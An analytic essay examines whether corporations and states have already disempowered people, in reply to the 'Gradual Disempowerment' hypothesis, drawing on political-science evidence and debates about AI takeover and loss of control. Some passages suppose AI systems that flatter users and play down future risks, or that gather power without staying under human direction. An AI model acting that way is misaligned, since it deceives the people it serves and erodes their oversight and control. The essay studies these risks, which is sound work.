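# The objection that corporations and states have already disempowered people, and the reply from the authors of "Gradual Disempowerment"

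## What is the gradual disempowerment argument, and what is the objection to it?

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how AI could end human influence over the future without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people have little say in what the economy produces, what their governments do or which ideas spread. Earlier discussion of catastrophic AI risk mostly concerned deliberate misuse, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, or an abrupt takeover by a system with goals of its own.

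Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. That July they presented an eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Many readers have asked whether gradual disempowerment has already happened. People live under states, corporations and other lasting institutions, which can do what no single person can and which nobody fully controls. If that is so, automated institutions might be survivable, or nothing new. Kulveit and colleagues answer that today's institutions still need people to run them, and that AI would remove that need.

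### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. People live within large systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, which shape their future. At present these systems are "fairly aligned": they broadly encourage and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two kinds of influence keep them that way. People steer the systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy (explicit influence). People also have a pull on the systems simply because the systems run on human work and thought (implicit influence).
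3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company that grows rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying against limits to automation.
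6. If several systems drift far enough, people become disempowered: they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they cannot even feed and protect themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

None of this requires AI systems to conspire or suddenly become much more capable. Each system may do exactly what its user asks. The pressure comes from competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to a firm that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in its military and administration falls behind one that automates. For this reason, "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that technical methods for making an AI follow its designers' intentions will not be enough. The paper also distinguishes its concern, that power could pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general, from power concentration, in which a few people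 end up with most of the power.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the word "alignment", which normally describes a single AI system, to whole societies. They define it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that present systems satisfy people completely or in every instance, and they take no position on whether those systems are ethical or just. A country could therefore count as fairly aligned and still be unjust. A list of harms done by corporations will not refute the first claim, so a critic has to show either that institutions fail people too badly to count as "fairly" aligned, or that people benefit from them for some reason other than having influence over them.

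The argument depends mostly on the distinction between explicit and implicit influence. Boycotts, strikes, donations and elections are all explicit. Implicit influence is less visible because nobody sets out to exercise it. Someone who buys a cup of coffee is not trying to steer the economy, but the purchase helps to pay the farmers, logistics workers and baristas behind it, and the buyer has money to spend mostly because they do work that other people want. "Gradual Disempowerment" reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Similarly, a cultural belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with that community.

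"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that implicit influence may well matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen an economy or a state without it. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that no one has observed what happens without implicit influence, so the argument has to rest on theory and partial examples.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, though people live comfortably on investments or a basic income. More and more economic activity serves purposes unrelated to people. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws are. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares the cultural effects to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools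 than ever for making and sharing their art but remain marginal within modern states.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is nominally rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

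### Three versions of the objection

Most versions of the objection start from the observation that corporations and states are far more capable than any individual, that they pursue ends no individual chose, and that no individual can switch them off. People draw quite different conclusions from this.

The precedent version treats history as a test that humanity has already passed:

1. People have long lived under institutions that are more powerful than they are and that nobody fully controls.
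2. They have done so without catastrophe, and many of them live better for it.
3. Automated institutions would resemble present ones in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore people can probably live under automated institutions too.

The continuity version says nothing about whether life has gone well:

1. Corporations and bureaucracies have been taking influence away from people for a long time.
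2. AI would take influence away by the same means, such as lobbying, concentrated wealth and unaccountable administration.
3. Therefore AI continues an old trend, and gradual disempowerment is not a distinct risk.

The baseline version attacks the word "disempowerment" itself:

1. People can lose control over institutions only if they have it.
2. People do not have it now, and perhaps never did.
3. Therefore the argument describes the loss of something that does not exist.

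The precedent version assumes that the present is at least tolerable, so a person who thinks modern corporations are a disaster cannot use it. That person can accept the continuity version or the baseline version, but neither is reassuring. If bureaucracies have been disempowering people for two centuries, with bad results, then a technology that speeds up the process is a reason to worry more. People often wrongly assume that if disempowerment is not new, it is nothing to fear.

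The continuity and baseline versions are also in tension. People's influence can only have declined over a long period if they once had some, so a critic who asserts both versions needs to explain what influence people had and when.

The precedent version works best against absolute disempowerment. Many people in history ate well under institutions they could not control. One commenter in an online debate about AI risk said that clever marketing sometimes leads people to buy duds, but that they are still much better off in a modern capitalist economy than in the Stone Age, when humans had more direct control. This point is weaker against relative disempowerment, because there the two sides disagree about values. Kulveit and colleagues say that being unable to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing would be an enormous loss for humanity even if living standards never fell, while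 someone who cares only about living standards would not count it as a loss.

### Where the objection comes from

The idea that corporations are already a kind of artificial intelligence is older than the 2025 paper, and several of the writers who developed it meant it as a complaint. The 2013 Quiet Babylon blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* borrows the term "singularity", the imagined point at which AI improves itself beyond human reach. The blogger wondered whether pursuing profit had long been close to, but never the same as, improving human lives, and whether the two had now diverged.

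In December 2017 the science fiction writer Charles Stross made the comparison at length in a talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, where he called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844, when a British law first let anyone register a company for a fee, without a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He argued that a company must bring in revenue to survive, whatever it makes, and that it will try to change its surroundings to keep the money coming. Car companies, for example, paid lobbyists to get laws that favoured cars over buses and trams.

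Stross also said that corporations relied entirely on human employees for their internal operation during their first century and a half. Now, he said, they are automating quickly and keep each person only as long as that person does the job more efficiently than software. He listed this as another trait of the slow AI, but it could equally be a reason to expect AI to make the future different from the past.

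Kulveit and colleagues cite Dominic Leggett for the view that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. In *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Leggett describes the corporate market as a machine with a single goal, the return on capital, and gives three reasons why it keeps to that goal. Limited liability lets investors pool money and risk only what they put in, so most of them care only about the return. The law requires managers to put shareholder value first, and anyone in the company who pushes for other priorities risks losing their position. Competition then lets the most ruthless companies attract more capital and expand. Leggett suggests that this machine may already be the sort of superintelligence the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about, and that it is almost certainly an existential threat.

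Leggett's account is about the strongest form of the continuity version. In it, human life and welfare have no value in the machine except where they are necessary for a return on capital. That exception is what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit influence. Leggett's bleak view of the present therefore gives them, if anything, more reason to fear what happens when human life and welfare are no longer necessary for that return.

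Other writers have used the comparison more loosely. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, used it to criticise the technology industry in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that corporations and future AIs both belong to a wider class of non-human optimisers, along with evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness, and politics, which optimises for electability. But he said they aren't alike in enough ways to push the comparison very far safely. The economist Brad DeLong described markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), and treated language models as only the latest wave.

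In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts in 2022, Katja Grace took the standard argument that AI will destroy or disempower humanity and replaced "AI system" with "corporation". The resulting argument is roughly that corporations tend to be goal-directed, because goal-directedness is profitable. Their goals will probably conflict with human ones, because nobody knows how to specify human goals properly, whereas "maximise revenue" is easy to specify and profitable for a while. Corporations can also do far more than individuals, so they should gradually accumulate power and resources until they control the future. Grace thought that this argument points at real problems with corporations, but that people do not generally consider those problems existentially deadly. She concluded that the original argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show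 that corporations will destroy or disempower humanity.

She also anticipated the obvious answers. Perhaps corporations don't destroy the world because they consist of humans who can rein them in somewhat, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. If so, she wrote, the argument about AI has to mention these features, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. This seems a fair demand, and Kulveit and colleagues partly meet it, since their argument centres on the fact that institutions are made up of humans.

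Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, put more weight on scale. They argued that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity because it contains relatively few people, whose values only partly agree and who find it very hard to coordinate, while AI systems can scale much further. This is a decent answer to the fear that one organisation will overpower everyone else, but a much weaker one to gradual disempowerment, where the problem is how all organisations behave together and no single one has to outgrow humanity.

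It also leaves out states, which can contain more than a billion people. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a separate reply to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation, so anyone looking for danger from human organisations should look at them first. The precedent version is harder to defend once states are included. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention seizures of property, the revocation of human rights and genocide. Supporters can still say that people have lived under powerful institutions "without catastrophe" only if they set the low standard of avoiding extinction or permanent collapse.

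A commenter raised the objection almost at once, in the discussion beneath the online announcement of "Gradual Disempowerment". The commenter thought the paper's argument was correct but complained that it ignored a broader trend of human disempowerment in favour of bureaucratic and corporate systems. Gradual disempowerment would merely continue that trend, the commenter wrote, so the paper had not explained why the risk from AI is distinct.

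In a later thread, a commenter objected that disempowerment implies losing control that people currently have, but the paper had defined that control poorly. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to turn off a data centre and stop running an AI model, they could not reliably make it happen, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. The commenter doubted that even a supermajority could do it, let alone quickly. Critics could then reasonably reply that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that AI has had little to do with either.

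The example is stronger evidence that people lack control than that they lack influence. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment as the inability to command resources or influence outcomes. A majority that cannot close a data centre on demand may still influence what the company does next year, through regulation, what they buy or the people who work there.

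## How much control do people have over corporations and states now?

All three versions of the objection assume that people have little control over institutions today. Whether that is true depends on which people. One voter cannot change a country's tax rates, but fifty million voters might be able to, and if they can't, a president or a major shareholder might. The baseline version, which holds that there is no control to lose, is true only if all of them are powerless. The precedent version requires only that ordinary people have lived tolerably without being in charge.

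### What a large majority can do

The commenter who raised the data centre example began with a more extreme standard, under which humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chooses will happen. The commenter then required only a majority of one country's citizens.

Another participant replied that a supermajority could get a data centre closed fairly reliably if it cared enough. In the United States, members of Congress have a reason to pass a law they know most voters want. The president would probably be part of the supermajority, and the law might pass even if not. The participant added that one could easily imagine a supermajority failing if it included no one powerful, but that this would show that some people have far more power than others, not that people collectively lack it.

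The first commenter answered that presidents and citizens often want different things, partly because power is so unevenly distributed. The commenter added that most people have lost control, whether or not someone else has it.

The reply still seems right about the example. A majority that has to win elections, pass a law and wait for the courts has some control, though it is slow and uncertain. Many of the obstacles also exist because people wanted them. Property rights, for example, protect citizens' houses as well as a company's data centre from a hostile majority. The example better supports the narrower claim that people cannot react quickly, which could matter a great deal if AI changes institutions faster than legislatures can respond.

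Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For humanity as a whole, they describe it as the "collective capacity to set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits". They accept that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. They give the ozone layer as an example of humanity exercising such control. People noticed that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the layer, agreed to ban them and enforced the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering.

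If that counts as control, the baseline version is too strong. Chin and colleagues stress that control depends on who has it and at what level, so a customer can have no control over a company that a government can regulate. But the definition is loose, because when goals emerge from markets and culture, it is hard to say whether humanity set them or just ended up with them. One successful ban also doesn't show how often humanity can do this. The continuity version gets some support, since Chin and colleagues argue that it has long been possible for people to lose control in their sense.

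### Whether policy follows public opinion

The best-known evidence on ordinary citizens' influence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th income percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded which side 43 prominent interest groups took, and whether the change happened within four years.

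When Gilens and Page considered each group separately, the support of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted whether a policy would pass. When they put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other groups neutral, a proposal had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent Americans supported it, and about 45% if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30% however many average citizens were in favour.

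Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. In their account, middle-income Americans still often get the policies they want, but only because affluent Americans happen to want the same ones.

That overlap is also the study's main weakness. When two groups nearly always agree, it is very hard to tell which one the government is listening to. The two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) ran simulations with similarly overlapping groups to test whether the method could detect real influence. When average citizens had a bit more than half the influence of the affluent, the method still estimated their influence as essentially zero in more than 20% of trials.

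Bashir also looked at the 185 cases in which most middle-income Americans disagreed with most affluent Americans. The middle-income group got the outcome it wanted 47% of the time. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted 98 wins for the affluent and 87 for the middle-income group in the same cases, a difference small enough to be chance. Over 22 years, that is about one extra win for the affluent every two years. Majorities of the two groups agreed on the other 89.6% of policies.

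A win can also mean blocking a change, which is much easier than passing one. Branham and colleagues found that policies favoured only by the affluent passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those favoured only by middle-income people. The affluent therefore seem to have an advantage, but they are far from dominant. The poor do worse, with a success rate of 18.6% for policies that they alone favoured, according to a University of Michigan account of Wlezien's analysis.

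The most recent challenge, Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), concerns a related method from Gilens's earlier work. To get around the overlap, Gilens looked only at policies where support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. In the 723 cases where the richest and poorest groups differed this much, policy seemed to respond to the affluent and not at all to the poor.

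Enns argues that this result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses in the whole. Here the two parts are policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did and policies that the poor liked more. Within each part, policies with more support among the poor were more likely to pass. But policies in the first part passed more often overall and tended to have less support among the poor, so combining the parts hid the trend. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to both groups, Gilens's method still found strong responsiveness to the affluent and none to the poor. The method would also imply that the US government ignored women, Democrats and independents for two decades, which is hard to believe.

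The data cannot show whether the government listens to the poor. When Enns simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, even the corrected method wrongly showed it responding to them. The analysis did find that policy tracks the general public's preferences at least as strongly as those of business groups. But the general public's preferences overlap almost completely with those of the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent could produce much the same result.

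Researchers who used Gilens's approach outside the United States, including in the Netherlands and Norway, also reported that policy responds mostly to the affluent. Enns reanalysed only US data, but the criticism of the method applies to those studies as well.

None of these studies tests the influence of the very rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th income percentile made just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Such families probably don't run the country. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but they couldn't test this with their data.

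A defender of the baseline version could point out that the Gilens and Page model explains only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed, so most of what the government does seems to have little to do with the preferences the model measures. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that nobody's preferences matter, because the missing influences could include billionaires, officials with their own views and the many interest groups that the study left out, as well as rules that make any change difficult. The claim that average Americans have no influence is much less well supported than its fame suggests, and even if it were true, it would mean that other people have more influence.

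### Whether leaders direct their institutions

Kulveit doubts that even leaders have much control. In an online debate with the researcher Tom Davidson, he rejected the idea that a few dozen people control a large state or corporation. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

Kulveit expects that AI systems inside an institution, too, will serve its interests rather than those of the people formally in charge. If the US government ran largely on AI and the systems served the state in general, officials would end up rubber-stamping decisions, and no human would have real power over the state. If the systems served the president personally, the country would have turned from a republic into a personal dictatorship, which he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight.

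This concedes much of the objector's premise. If prime ministers already serve the state more than they direct it, a state with no one in charge isn't entirely new.

Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI systems' goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a similar view in another discussion. He doubted that people would lose power in the way "Gradual Disempowerment" describes if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions with little effort or expense. He worried more about some people using AI to seize power from others.

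Shareholders are perhaps the best example for Davidson and Greenblatt's side. Someone defending "Gradual Disempowerment" said they had very little idea what the companies they owned shares in were doing, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in their own companies. A critic agreed but said that companies still mostly do what benefits their owners, which is why people are happy to buy shares. If AI-run companies still had human shareholders, those shareholders would presumably receive the profits and could spend them however they liked. This reply works well for wealth but less well for control, because a shareholder can get rich from a company without any say in what it does.

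Much of the disagreement is about whether good AI advice would help leaders keep their power. Optimists argue that people don't want to lose power, so a leader would ask an AI system what was going to happen and, if the outlook was bad, how to prevent it. Pessimists argue that an AI that follows people's preferences will also follow their short-sighted ones, so someone who prefers to avoid disruption can get the help they ask for and still end up powerless.

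A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" added that leaders might knowingly give up power. A leader might accept a deal that brings a hundred years of wealth and power before an AI takes over. If enough leaders took such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up. Leaders could agree among themselves to refuse, but they would then have to decide how to divide the gains from cooperating, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

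Kulveit is probably right that leaders have less freedom than their titles suggest, but other people hold some of the power that leaders lack. A chief executive who sacrifices profits for a personal cause may lose the job because directors and investors object. A prime minister who ignores the party may lose its support in Parliament. Competition also limits leaders, but nobody decides that a company must match its rival's prices or close. Kulveit's claim is therefore more convincing about competition between institutions than about struggles for power inside them.

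### Whether the British monarchy is a good precedent

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that someone can keep formal power but lose control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax authority, descends from bodies that have collected customs for the Crown since about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had a lot of say in setting customs duties and could spend the money. The government still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Kulveit thinks humans could end up in a similar position, with AI systems collecting income and running governments in their name.

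A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I went against Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. His son got the throne back but had to accept more restrictions. James II then clashed with Parliament and lost the throne to a king who agreed to give up more power. The American colonies broke away in a violent revolution, and Louis XVI of France was beheaded. After that, the commenter argued, British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they could see what happened to kings who didn't. The equivalent for AI would be AI systems taking over some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

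The commenter thought that persuasion also mattered, though less than the threat of revolution. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them came to agree that the people should have more power. AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch could have a similar effect. However, the court at Versailles read Voltaire because very few of the writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make engaging writing plentiful on every side, so even a small group defending human control might be able to compete.

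Another commenter said that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. They depended on wealthy landowners and nobles, who put up with a king partly because a royal court could settle their disputes with relatively little bloodshed. If a king became unpopular enough, the nobles would remove him.

The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. It is weaker evidence that people can lose power without noticing, because several of these kings fought hard to keep theirs. The power that kings lost also went to other people, first nobles, members of Parliament and ministers, and eventually voters, so the example doesn't show humans as a whole losing power.

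### Power concentration and the disempowerment of everyone

Most of the evidence that people lack control today has the same problem. The advantage of affluent Americans, the influence of business groups and the possible influence of billionaires are all examples of some people having more power than others. At the extreme, such evidence would show that power is concentrated in a few people, not that nobody has any.

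Whether an institution answers to a small group or to nobody can matter even to people with no power. Even a small and selfish ruling group needs food and breathable air, and usually has friends and children who need them too, so an institution that answers to it has at least some reason to keep the world fit for humans. An institution that answers to nobody may have no such reason. The remedies also differ. Breaking up a monopoly or limiting political donations would shift power from some people to others, but it would do little about competitive pressures that push every institution to hand decisions to AI.

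Several critics of "Gradual Disempowerment" expect AI to concentrate power among some people, and doubt that everyone would lose it. One of them asked for a plausible story in which power ends up with AI systems whose goals no human shares, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Many people today have little power over the institutions they live under, but in every case above some people still have a good deal, so present-day inequality cannot serve as that story.

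## What would change if institutions no longer needed people?

States and companies depend on human work. The people who do it can refuse, and an institution that ruins them damages itself. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this dependence restrains today's institutions, and that AI would end it by doing the work instead.

The precedent version of the objection assumes that automated institutions would resemble present ones in the respects that matter, and the reply is that they would not. The reply to the continuity version is that AI would remove a check that has survived the long decline in people's influence. The reply to the baseline version is that people who control nothing may still have something that an institution needs.

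### What people can withhold

Many states raise much of their money by taxing wages. People can reduce that revenue by striking, hiding earnings or emigrating, and a government that wants more revenue has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax the profits of a few automated companies instead.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, so a ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd may not know in advance whether they will obey. Armed drones and automated surveillance could remove that uncertainty. Developers could train such systems to refuse unlawful orders, but the refusal would depend on whoever chose the training rather than on the consciences of thousands of soldiers.

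Officials rarely refuse outright, but they have discretion. A benefits clerk can overlook a missed deadline, delay a cruel instruction or tell a journalist about it. In an online discussion, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" said that a bureaucracy can only do things that human minds can think of and that people are willing to carry out. AI would loosen both limits. It could apply a harsh rule in every case and devise measures that no official would have thought of.

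Workers can strike and consumers can boycott. Most consumers have money to spend because they work, so automation threatens both kinds of pressure.

Labour's share of US GDP, which "Gradual Disempowerment" puts at about 60%, is a rough measure of how much the economy depends on workers. One would expect the share to fall if workers were slowly losing bargaining power, but an ordinary boom in profits would also lower it.

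Ideas can't spread without living people, so self-destructive beliefs tend to die out even if no one deliberately withholds anything. If AI systems produced and exchanged most ideas, a belief could spread no matter how much it harmed people. Davidson, who is sceptical of most of the paper, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. But he thinks people would still limit which ideas spread, because they would have most of the money and would choose what to read and watch. He also expects that people who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who did well.

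### Bargaining power and the limit on harm

The dependence reply combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people can bargain with an institution that needs them. The second is that the institution would collapse if it harmed them too much. The second can be true without the first. A farmer who ploughs with horses has to feed them, even though the horses cannot bargain.

Soldiers who refuse orders and workers who strike are bargaining. Self-destructive beliefs tend to die out with the people who hold them, which is an example of the limit on harm. Taxes involve both bargaining and the limit on harm, since people can threaten not to pay, and a government that impoverishes them will collect less whether or not they protest.

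Neither claim implies that people will live well. Bargaining takes coordination, and strikers risk their jobs or worse. The limit on harm protects people only as far as the institution needs them to function, so it does little for someone too old or ill to work. An institution can also treat its workers very badly for a long time before it collapses. Someone who defended the paper online conceded that institutions' dependence on people does not exactly limit how much they can disempower them, and claimed only that it tends to give people some bargaining power.

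An invented example shows how that power could disappear. A state raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxing people's work. Half the workers threaten to strike, which would cost the state 40, unless it grants a demand that would cost 10. If the state cares only about money, it grants the demand. AI then takes over 90% of the work, and the state taxes AI's output at the same rate.

| | State revenue | Part from human work | Cost of the strike | Cost of the demand | What the state does |
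|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80 | 40 | 10 | Grants the demand |
| AI does 90% of the work | 100 | 8 | 4 | 10 | Refuses |
| AI also raises revenue to 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 10 | Depends on what those in charge want |

The state also has less reason to avoid harming its workers. If it treated them so badly that none of them could work, it would lose 80 before AI and 8 afterwards.

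In the last row, granting the demand costs the state only 1% of its revenue. A state that cares only about money still refuses, because granting it costs 10 and refusing costs only 4, but leaders who care even slightly about their citizens could grant it and barely notice the expense.

Participants in an online debate about "Gradual Disempowerment" disagreed about how much supporting people would cost. A critic estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of GDP today and expected that share to fall as AI grew the economy. A defender replied that food is a minimal standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would cost far more.

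The example assumes that all workers matter equally, but AI might leave people with the few jobs that everything else depends on. If the remaining 10% of the work included running the power stations, a strike could cause a loss much greater than 4. People would then keep their leverage until AI could do those jobs too.

### Whether owners could stay in power

Many people already have power without working. Heirs, landlords and retired shareholders live on what they own, and they keep it when they stop being useful. If this arrangement can last, people in general might live as owners once AI does the work.

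Davidson applies this reasoning to a whole economy. People would no longer earn wages, but some would own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages either, all income would go to the human owners. If they did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the bare cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give people the money. Competition would not force owners to give up their capital either, because an owner could let AI systems run a business without oversight and still keep the profits.

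The result would be extreme power concentration, with a small fraction of people owning nearly everything. Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work had no economic value. He disagrees about whether the owners and leaders would lose power too. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI did what its users intended, but guesses this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

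The usual answer is that idle owners still depend on other people. Judges, police officers and managers enforce the owners' claims, and most of them have property that they also want the law to protect. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge for the view that owning capital will not be enough to keep humans in power.

David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, made a similar case to Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in August 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, he said, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Human owners of a machine economy might be in a worse position, because they would neither produce anything nor decide what happened.

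Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period first, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce again. A government might then consider it "criminally decadent" for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings. But he admits that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small income from their property forever.

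The aristocrats are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. They lost much of their share of national wealth, but they did not starve, and the wealth they missed out on went to other people.

Competition might force owners to give up control even if nobody took their property. A defender of the paper proposed a simple model in which two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, compete and only the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, on the condition that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

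A critic answered that the condition would put Team B at almost no disadvantage if its AI did what the team intended. The AI could gather power by exactly the same methods and defer to people only about how to use it in the long run. Making the AI this reliable might delay Team B, but only once. People will slow their team down permanently if staying in charge means approving decisions as they are made, but they may hardly slow it down if it means only setting the team's aims.

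Critics often suggest giving everyone a personal AI representative that is aligned with them, meaning it would reliably do what they intended. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help only a little, because states and corporations would have AI representatives too and could usually pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers but might still outwit them, since they are human. If that person had to rely on a cheap AI model against the company's most powerful one, they would probably lose.

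The company's AI systems could also share information and pursue a single goal, while personal representatives would work for millions of people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would need something like a state designed to empower its citizens.

This is convincing about ordinary people but less so about owners, since the company's powerful AI may be working for its shareholders. Kulveit expects that AI to serve the company itself, so his dispute with Davidson is largely about who directs institutions today.

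### Whether the last step is ordinary misalignment

The commenter who complained that the paper ignored a broader trend also disputed its claim that institutions have largely served people. In the commenter's view, people benefited even though their institutions were poorly aligned. Pursuing GDP made people richer, but the further economies push it, the more the results differ from what a democracy is supposed to deliver. The commenter's example was growing inequality.

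This is partly a disagreement about words, because Kulveit and colleagues count an institution as aligned if people get what they want from it, whatever the reason. The more important question is why growth was good for people. If it was good because companies and states needed healthy, educated workers with money to spend, the benefits may end when institutions no longer need those workers. If people gained mainly because growth made goods cheap, AI could keep making goods cheaper, but somebody would still have to give money to people who had neither wages nor capital.

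The same commenter argued that the final step is a traditional failure of AI alignment, because people can lose all control only if the AI systems that replace the last human decision-makers do not do what people want.

That depends on which people lose power. An AI system that faithfully obeys a company's directors could put every employee out of work, so most people could lose their bargaining power without any misalignment in the usual technical sense. The commenter's point is much stronger for the directors, who would also have to lose control for no human to have any.

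Davidson describes one way this might happen, in which AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned, flattering their users and playing down future risks. Companies would sell such systems because customers liked them, and people who didn't insist on the truth would outcompete those who did. Davidson finds this worth considering but doubts it would last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and he expects them to be either trustworthy enough to make progress or so untrustworthy that the problem becomes an ordinary AI takeover.

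### A continuing trend or a break

"Gradual Disempowerment" has several authors, who do not seem to agree about how new the danger is. Duvenaud thinks there will be a break with the past. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them.

In the online thread where another participant raised the data centre example, a commenter who is apparently one of Duvenaud's co-authors saw gradual disempowerment more as a continuation of historical trends. The commenter contrasted this with Duvenaud's emphasis on what happens once humans become redundant. They also placed AI in a wider group of technologies that process information, model people and help turn money into influence, and tentatively suggested algorithmic trading and marketing as earlier examples. A critic replied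 that any such trend was a couple of decades old at most.

Both descriptions can be true. In the invented example, the cost of a strike falls steadily as AI takes over the work, but the state's decision changes only once, when AI does 75% of the work and a strike becomes cheaper than meeting the demand. So the continuity version could be right that AI extends an old trend and still be wrong that nothing new will happen.

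### Whether people could reverse it

People have reformed or overthrown many bad institutions, often because enough insiders stopped cooperating. An institution that runs on AI would have few insiders who could refuse to cooperate. This is a serious problem for the precedent version of the objection, since people who survived bad institutions in the past usually kept some means of changing them.

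Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to restore it. People could be permanently disempowered while alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the AI or revise the arrangement.

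Davidson thinks the slow pace would help, because people would understand the problem better as it developed, have strong reasons to solve it and be able to use AI to do so. This is a good reason to expect some response, but people may not notice the problem in time. In the example, workers lose their leverage when AI does three quarters of the work, when public services may still be as good as ever. If Duvenaud is right about the long comfortable period, people could lose the ability to bargain years before they had anything to complain about.

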